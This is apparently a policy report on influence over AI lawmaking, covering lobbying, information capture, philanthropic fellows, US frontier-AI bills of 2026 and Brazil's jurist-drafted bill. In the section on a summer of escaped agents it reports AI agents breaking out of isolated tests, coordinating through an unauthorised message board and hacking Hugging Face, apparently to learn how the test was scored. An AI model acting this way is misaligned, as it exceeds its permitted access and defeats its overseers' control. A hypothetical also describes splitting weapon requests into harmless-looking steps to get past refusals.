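Tran and colleagues interpret their results using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice to it, while an honest broker widens or clarifies the choice. Suppose an agency asks how to make sure that developers test their models. A company that argues only for voluntary testing is an issue advocate, and so is a campaign group that argues only for licensing. An honest broker would describe both options and others between them, explain the evidence for each, and leave the decision to officials.

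The data cannot support the researchers' conclusion that civil society organisations act as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. The researchers call civil society organisations honest brokers because they often cite every type of source, but the study did not record which policies a comment recommended or whether it agreed with the sources it cited. A campaign group could cite forty studies, all chosen to support one ban. Tran and colleagues accept that they measured only a commenter's capacity to broaden or narrow the evidence. Their figures are good evidence of which groups document their claims, but little evidence of which groups present the options fairly.

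They also criticise companies for demanding evidence-based policy while citing so little evidence. The criticism is fair when a company makes claims about its own products, since it has the data. It is weaker as a general charge, because advocates of evidence-based regulation put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a burdensome rule. An opponent can reasonably argue that the agency has not met that burden.

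Nobody knows how much the citations influenced the agencies, because many of the proceedings have not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite research on other subjects that gives reasons to doubt the citations had much influence. In a study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect a rule against a later lawsuit.

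### Information capture

Information capture is a form of regulatory capture in which companies steer a decision through the information officials receive. They can do this without making false statements.

A company can make its claims harder to check by sending an agency thousands of technical pages. The agency has to consider the comments it receives, which leaves officials less time to check the claims. Small organisations may be unable to read the material, let alone answer it. A company can also move the argument from policy to engineering details that few outsiders understand.

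A company can also be selective in reporting data that only it has. Suppose a developer runs five tests of whether its model will help someone make a biological weapon. In four tests, the model refuses 99% of requests. In the fifth, the tester breaks each request into harmless-looking steps, and the model helps 30% of the time. If the developer reports only the first four tests, everything it tells officials is true, but officials who cannot test the model themselves will not discover the problem. California's legislative staff were in a similar position when they had to use leaked figures about GPT-4 to check a threshold in SB 1047.

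*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that lawmakers accept this dependence because they know they lack expertise. They turn to experts, but in AI the experts are often dominant technology companies with an interest in the answer. The danger grows when a technology changes quickly and a few companies control most of the resources.

In comments on the 40 dockets, businesses supplied fewer citations than most other groups, which is evidence against capture by volume. This does not rule out capture through exclusive data, because a citation count does not include test results that a company left out.

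Earlier interviews suggest a similar pattern. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank members, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

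| Method of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which questions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding data | 9 |
| The social or intellectual status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
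| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Companies set the agenda, for example by arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or by publishing voluntary safety policies that legislators treat as the starting point. A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to debate technical details, which the staffer compared to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

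Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, although critics of AI laws often warn of this. Most interviewees thought that industry had not captured US policy so far.

The counts record what interviewees considered important, not how often companies used a method or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and a prepared list can influence people's answers. The researchers avoided an obvious bias by leaving out current employees of AI developers, but this also excluded people who know what the companies actually do.

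### Counting the lobbyists

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) measures the scale of lobbying more directly, using federal lobbying disclosures that mention AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports AI regulation.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
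| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |

The last row counts pairs of lobbyists and clients, so a lobbyist with five clients is counted five times. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairs in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

The growth is real, but the figures overstate the attention AI receives, because a lobbyist who mentioned it once in a year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Corporate clients also want different things, so a hospital company and a chip designer may both lobby on AI without agreeing about any bill. Tanglis and O'Grady blame the surge for the lack of federal regulation, but they counted lobbyists without examining what each one asked for or obtained.

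Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities searched news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists are more likely to report conflicts than routine meetings, so the study is better evidence of the range of methods companies use than of how common each one is.

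### Congressional staff on philanthropic salaries

Wei and colleagues examined only corporate influence, but others also try to influence AI policy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows who worked on policy in Washington. Most of the foundation's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported many groups in effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

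The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created in 2022", according to an extract from the article in The Living Library. Since 1970, federal law has allowed non-profits to pay such salaries. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, lists the senators whose offices had fellows. The senators included Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, develop AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

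Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules on present harms, which would also suit technology companies. Open Philanthropy's early backing of OpenAI, noted in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, added to the suspicion. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Horizon was a separate organisation, but that its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

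The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. It found that Horizon received $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation. Some fellows worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority for such chips. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

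Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology, and lets the host office decide what they work on. Some fellows have publicly criticised the apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Banks case also shows little about influence, because many politicians supported export controls for reasons of military competition, and his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* acknowledges in a related case that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

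It is therefore uncertain whether the fellows tilted the agenda. They worked for the senators who mattered most in 2023, and one adviser in a senator's office can have more influence than many lobbyists. But Congress did not adopt Blumenthal's licensing plan, and opponents soon organised. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign led by IBM and Meta against strict rules for advanced models. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said that such models "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. There is no good evidence that rules on present harms would have passed without the fellows.

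Technology companies have also paid for congressional staff. Wei and colleagues cite 2023 reporting that Google and Microsoft were among the funders. The former staffer they interviewed thought technical advisers sometimes made offices less likely to support extreme regulation. The objection to privately paid staff applies at least as strongly when a company pays, because the company profits directly from favourable rules.

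The best defence of the fellowships is that Congress lacked, and still lacks, people who understand the technology. In October 2026, Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is…* that apparently no member of the House employed a personal staffer who worked only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire one. Most technical knowledge came from committee staff, who prepared briefings for members.

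A shortage of staff is a reason to hire experts, but not a reason for a foundation to choose and pay them. The arrangement may even reduce the pressure on Congress to pay for its own experts. It is also likely to last. The Horizon Fellowship recruited in 2026 for places starting in 2027, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

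Suspicion about who funds safety groups has also persisted. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Political money now comes from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a fund of more than $100 million from opponents of regulation, including the investor Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It also describes the rise of rival funds that support AI safety.

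### Possible remedies

Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and has already been useful. Public Citizen could count AI lobbyists only because the law requires them to report their work. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to limit industry influence. Horizon already publishes a list of its fellows, but the argument about them continues.

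Conflict-of-interest rules also handle financial interests better than beliefs. A foundation that fears extinction may care intensely about export controls even if it gains nothing financially from them. Congress could require privately paid staff to name their funders in the documents they prepare, and bar them from working on bills that would benefit those funders financially. These rules would help members judge the advice, but members who cannot evaluate a technical claim still would not know whether it is true just from knowing who paid for it.

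Public technical staff would give members of Congress another source of advice and reduce the need for donated staff. Wei and colleagues suggest fully funding NIST, the federal standards agency, to build expertise inside government. Pay is an obstacle because companies are eager to hire officials who have written AI rules. Party control is another because, according to Irwin, the majority party hires most committee experts, so an election can replace much of the expertise in the House.

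A non-partisan office, like Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, would provide more continuity and could give both parties a common body of evidence. Tran and colleagues point to a study of congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited were cited by both political sides.

Public funding would help civil society groups take part before anyone has written a proposal, which is when one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought access mattered most. These groups have far fewer lobbyists than businesses and less access to private meetings, as campaigners also complained during the drafting of the EU's code of practice. Help with writing comments would probably achieve little, because their comments already contain more evidence than those of businesses. More consultation could slow down legislation, however, and funding from philanthropists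 would probably lead to another dispute like the one over Horizon.

Independent access to models is the most direct remedy for capture through exclusive data. In the five-test example, an outside researcher could run the fifth test and publish the result. Access is not enough if companies choose and pay the evaluators, or if academics depend on the same companies for computing power. The government also needs its own evaluators. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October 2026 the federal AI task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. Unless its writers can test the models themselves, they will have to rely on the results developers choose to share.

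## The US Congress after the extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the technology they were building could kill everyone. Congress still had few people who understood AI, but within days dozens of members called for urgent action. By early December, legislators, a developer and a campaign group had proposed at least six new or revised texts, none of which Congress had passed.

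The warnings did not cause all of this activity. Several bills predated them, AI agents had escaped from tests during the summer, and members were campaigning for the midterm elections in November.

### The bills that came first

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had worked together on AI since 2023. That year they published a framework that proposed an independent body to license companies that develop models like GPT-4 or sell AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Their 2025 bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.

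Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. This federal preemption of state laws would have affected California's SB 53.

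OpenAI had also published a blueprint for federal rules two days earlier, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A safety group thought the Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Citizen told Gizmodo that the draft would take away the states' tools and rely on federal testing schemes that did not yet exist.

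On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the June draft according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its duties increase with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The bill would still override state laws, but only for a few specific functions instead of everything to do with developing models.

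In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with the improvements. He named no specific suggestions, so it is unclear from his account who was responsible for which changes. Still, his account suggests that ordinary consultation could change a federal AI bill in seven weeks without public alarm.

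The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* is oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. It might therefore have covered an accident during testing more easily than the EU's AI Act, which exempts most research before a product goes on sale.

A third proposal, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut an AI system down.

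### A summer of escaped agents

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of how well they could hack. METR, the American evaluator that also advises the EU, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that agents had escaped from its tests.

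In September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors.

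This is the best-documented case in 2026 of an expert statement leading to a federal bill, because the sponsors themselves say the statement led to it. The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI down, but the bill would require evidence-gathering to inform officials about when slowing it might be necessary.

### The warnings of 8 September

Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned, giving up his shares. On 8 September he wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", possibly by the end of the decade. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

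Coxon's financial sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere. AI company employees may also know of test results that outsiders have not seen. But the posts that Solender quotes describe what developers believe, and report no new experiment that other scientists could check. They add little to the 2023 extinction statement as evidence of the size of the risk. By September 2026, however, legislators could connect the warnings to actual failures of control in the hacking incidents, though these were far less severe than extinction.

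Members of both parties responded, most of them Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI would be "so straightforward" compared with reducing the national debt. In his 13 September newsletter, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years and was not sure that everyone in Congress had. He also described himself as far from an expert.

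The warnings made some legislators more sceptical. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Democrat still accepted that Congress needed to understand AI better. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for careful policymaking.

On 13 September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who controlled its timetable, said that Congress should not smother innovation. The next day President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The House was due to meet for only four more days before a six-week recess.

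### A committee to do the learning

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. As of 11 September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the midterms. Some members disliked the idea because the committee might take work from existing ones, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support.

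The anonymous senior Democrat supported it, reasoning that other offices would waste staff time learning about AI if a committee could "do that work for me".

A select committee could help with the shortage of expertise in Congress by hiring technical staff to work only on AI. It would help less if other members left learning about AI to the committee, since they would still have to vote on its recommendations. Its members would also be politicians, so it would not be an independent expert body. The main proposal for that alternative in September was part of a bill to ban superintelligence.

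### New support for old bills

The warnings' quickest effect on legislation was to publicize existing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill, while Trahan and Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the warnings had "breathed new life" into these proposals. The proposals competed with many others, since members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

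Hawley and Blumenthal based their case on hacking incidents rather than on extinction, though the extinction warnings may have made their letter timely. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's computer systems, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. A legislator who considered Coxon's prediction absurd could accept this argument.

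### Talks on a duty of care

On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Negotiations had probably started before the warnings, since the bill was already that close.

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the plan a day later. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able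 to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

The people in the talks described the danger differently from the Anthropic employees. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Neither mentioned AI systems escaping human control, the main fear behind the warnings.

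An argument about extinction became a proposal about misuse within three days. One practical reason is that the government already employs experts on nuclear and biological weapons who can test whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to build one, while nobody has an accepted test for whether a model would try to kill everyone. The negotiators may also have thought that a proposal about weapons would attract more Republican votes.

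On 16 September, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They included the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The coalition described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to check models before even internal use, and states to remain free to adopt stricter laws. The Senate plan, as Rozen described it, did not meet the last demand.

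### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed the most drastic response, a bill to ban AI "superintelligence". They published it on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders had already accepted the argument behind it. An earlier bill he wrote with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have stopped the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law, and it opened with the 2023 pause letter and warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Coxon's post is therefore more likely to have influenced the new bill's timing than to have inspired it.

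The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

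The first definition might already cover existing products. It has no compute threshold and does not specify how broad a "broad range" must be. California's working group had found a model outperforming most specialists on a test in 2025. Read literally, the definition could oblige the government to destroy models that millions of people use. The second definition is closer to what the Anthropic employees feared, but nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government.

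These difficulties matter more than they would in a reporting law, because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and begun reviewing models. A board of experts would advise the agency. The pause follows the strong version of the precautionary principle and could last for years if the agency were slow to write its rules.

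### Anthropic's draft

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. The company confirmed this and said the draft contained proposals it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft's main ideas were therefore older than the warnings from Anthropic's employees.

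Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each developer and its models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

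Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused technology firms of dictating acceptable body counts. The accusation is partly unfair because the numbers in Anthropic's draft match those in SB 53, which California's legislators adopted. But the draft would use them to limit when the government could act, while SB 53 uses them to help determine which dangers a developer must plan for and disclose.

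The word "imminent" could be a greater obstacle than either number. If experts estimate a 1% chance that a model will contribute, within five years, to a disaster that kills a million people, the expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths, or 200 times the threshold. A judge could still decide that a danger spread over five years is not imminent. Most arguments about extinction describe this kind of risk, with a low or disputed probability and no date.

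Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found more problems with the draft. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored California's bills, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

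Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

One reason to involve a court is that officials could misuse a power to halt a company's product. Hashim himself writes that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. The company's position was also not new, since in 2024 it had asked California to restrict enforcement before any harm occurred. But a judge can correct abuses without approving every order in advance. The Senate negotiators' plan would have let the government act first and a company sue afterwards.

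After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Three bills after the midterms

The Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027 in the November elections. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cited models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Beyer cited the same incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts", and said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff followed with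 the MONITOR Act.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the earlier texts.

| Text and authors | When duties apply | What counts as dangerous | Who must prove what | State laws |
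|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July (Obernolte and Trahan) | After training with more than 10^26 operations; more duties for larger developers | Catastrophic risk | Developers report; independent auditors check the larger ones | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| Senate talks, September (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | For the most advanced models | Catastrophic risk, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons | Developers show reasonable precautions if asked | Overrides state laws on certain catastrophic risks |
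| Superintelligence ban, September (Sanders and Casar) | During development | Broadly human-level ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | Developers wait until an agency has rules and a review process | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
| Anthropic's draft, October | At periodic evaluations | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The government persuades a court | Overrides state laws on frontier AI and prevents states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |
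| Revised FRONTIER Act, November (Trahan) | At evaluations by independent organisations | Left largely to evaluation; no binding federal standards | Developers undergo evaluation | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, November (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Developers satisfy government evaluators | Leaves stronger laws in place |
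| MONITOR Act, December (Schiff) | Before release | A model that the regulator refuses to approve | Developers obtain approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The most important difference arises when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's draft keeps the model available unless the government can convince a judge, while MONITOR keeps it off the market until the regulator approves it. Anthropic's draft therefore risks more false negatives, and MONITOR more false positives.

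The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three late bills that directly addresses AI systems that improve AI. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The government would test models itself, through evaluators placed inside the companies, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models cause others.

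This matches the employees' fears much more closely than the Senate plan did. It also meets all three of the coalition's demands, although the sponsors did not credit the letter and may have reached the same conclusions independently.

The bill's timetable is slow given the urgency of the arguments for it. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other duties would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI systems might achieve full self-improvement in 2027. But a quicker start might leave too little time to write standards and hire evaluators, which is partly why the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules.

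Campaigners continued to draft their own legislation. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill by Hamza Chaudhry. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed an advanced system and would ban the most dangerous systems.

### From overriding state laws to setting a minimum

Between June and December, preemption changed more than any other part of the federal proposals. The first Obernolte–Trahan draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. None of the three leading bills in December would have displaced a stronger state law. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

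Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules, and that models built in one state affect people in all of them. Opponents answer that Congress would replace working laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with federal rules that might be weaker or arrive late. The warnings strengthened the opponents' case, since a legislator who expects a disaster within a few years has little reason to suspend the only existing safeguards. A fixed federal rule is also riskier when the technology changes quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, for instance, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

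The change may owe as much to party politics. Trahan's revised bill lacked the preemption and the Republican co-author that her first version had. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is better evidence of a wider shift, because she is a Republican and praised the bill for leaving room for Utah and other states to set safeguards. However, she was its only Republican sponsor.

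### Voluntary commitments in place of a law

The White House acted before Congress but created no binding duties. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition, so it neither added nor removed any duties.

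The new name could still confuse legislators. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, and Sanders and Casar want to ban something close to that. The administration's use of the term also covers an email filter. If a bill used the word without defining it, judges would have to guess which meaning Congress intended.

The accord now has deadlines. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The administration will publish minimum standards for companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027. The coalition's demands had included independent audits, but it had wanted them to be mandatory.

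Trump also softened his language. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November, the day Jacobs and Trahan released their proposals, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

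The president's position matters because he can veto a bill. The Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will need Republican support in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

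## Brazil and China: bills first drafted by legal scholars

In Brazil and China, legal scholars wrote complete drafts of a general AI law, whereas politicians, campaigners and a company wrote the American proposals of 2026. Brazil's Senate commissioned the Brazilian draft and passed an amended version in December 2024. The Chinese drafts were unofficial, and China still has no general AI law.

### The bill Brazil's Senate wanted to replace

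Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of its Congress, passed Bill 21/2020 on 29 September 2021. The bill set out principles such as non-discrimination, transparency and safety, according to Palhares (2021) in *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal*, but it had no penalties for companies that ignored them. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a technical note from the Brazilian research institution FGV, treated this gap as one of the bill's main problems.

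Liability was the bill's most controversial issue, according to the journal article *O Marco Regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021) explains that developers and operators would generally have had to pay for harm only if they were at fault. A person wrongly refused a loan by an automated system would usually have had to prove that a company was careless, despite having little access to the software.

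Critics also thought the Chamber had rushed the vote without consulting enough people. *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post for the Brazilian internet research institute IRIS, called the bill "a tragedy" and suggested that the drafters had kept it weak to leave companies free.

The Senate had two AI bills of its own. On 17 February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to write one text that could replace all three.

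### Eighteen jurists and nine hundred pages

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of Brazil's highest courts, chaired the commission. As rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, a scholar of data protection law, led the drafting. Several other members specialised in data protection, including Danilo Doneda, who died before the commission finished, and Bruno Bioni. Bioni had already spoken about Bill 21/2020 at a hearing in the Chamber, and Data Privacy Brasil, the organisation he founded, had followed up with written advice in its *Nota Técnica* (2021).

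Cueva described the commission's work in Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the speech he gave when he delivered its report. The jurists held twelve public panels over four days in April and May 2022 and received 102 written submissions. In June they held a two-day international seminar, where the speakers included two European Commission officials, an IBM executive and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who later supported California's SB 1047.

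The commission delivered its report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), on 6 December 2022. The report runs to about 900 pages, but the draft law and the reasons for it fill only about 50. Most of the rest is testimony, written submissions and a study of AI regulators in 31 OECD countries. Readers can therefore check much of what the drafters heard, which is harder to do for the drafters of the EU's list of high-risk uses.

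No engineer could join the commission, because the Senate's rules allowed only people with legal training. A coalition of digital rights groups, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, objected that it also had no Black or Indigenous members and drew too heavily on certain regions. IRIS presents the public panels as the commission's response. About 60 people spoke at them, a quarter of them Black. One of the speakers wrote the IRIS post.

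The panels only partly made up for the commission's narrow membership, because speakers could advise the drafters but could not vote on the text. Computer scientists explained what AI is and how to make it reliable. But the panel on risk levels and the precautionary principle consisted mostly of legal and policy researchers, where an engineer might have said which failures were likely. Data Privacy Brasil, which already had a member on the commission, also had a considerable share of the hearings, with three speakers.

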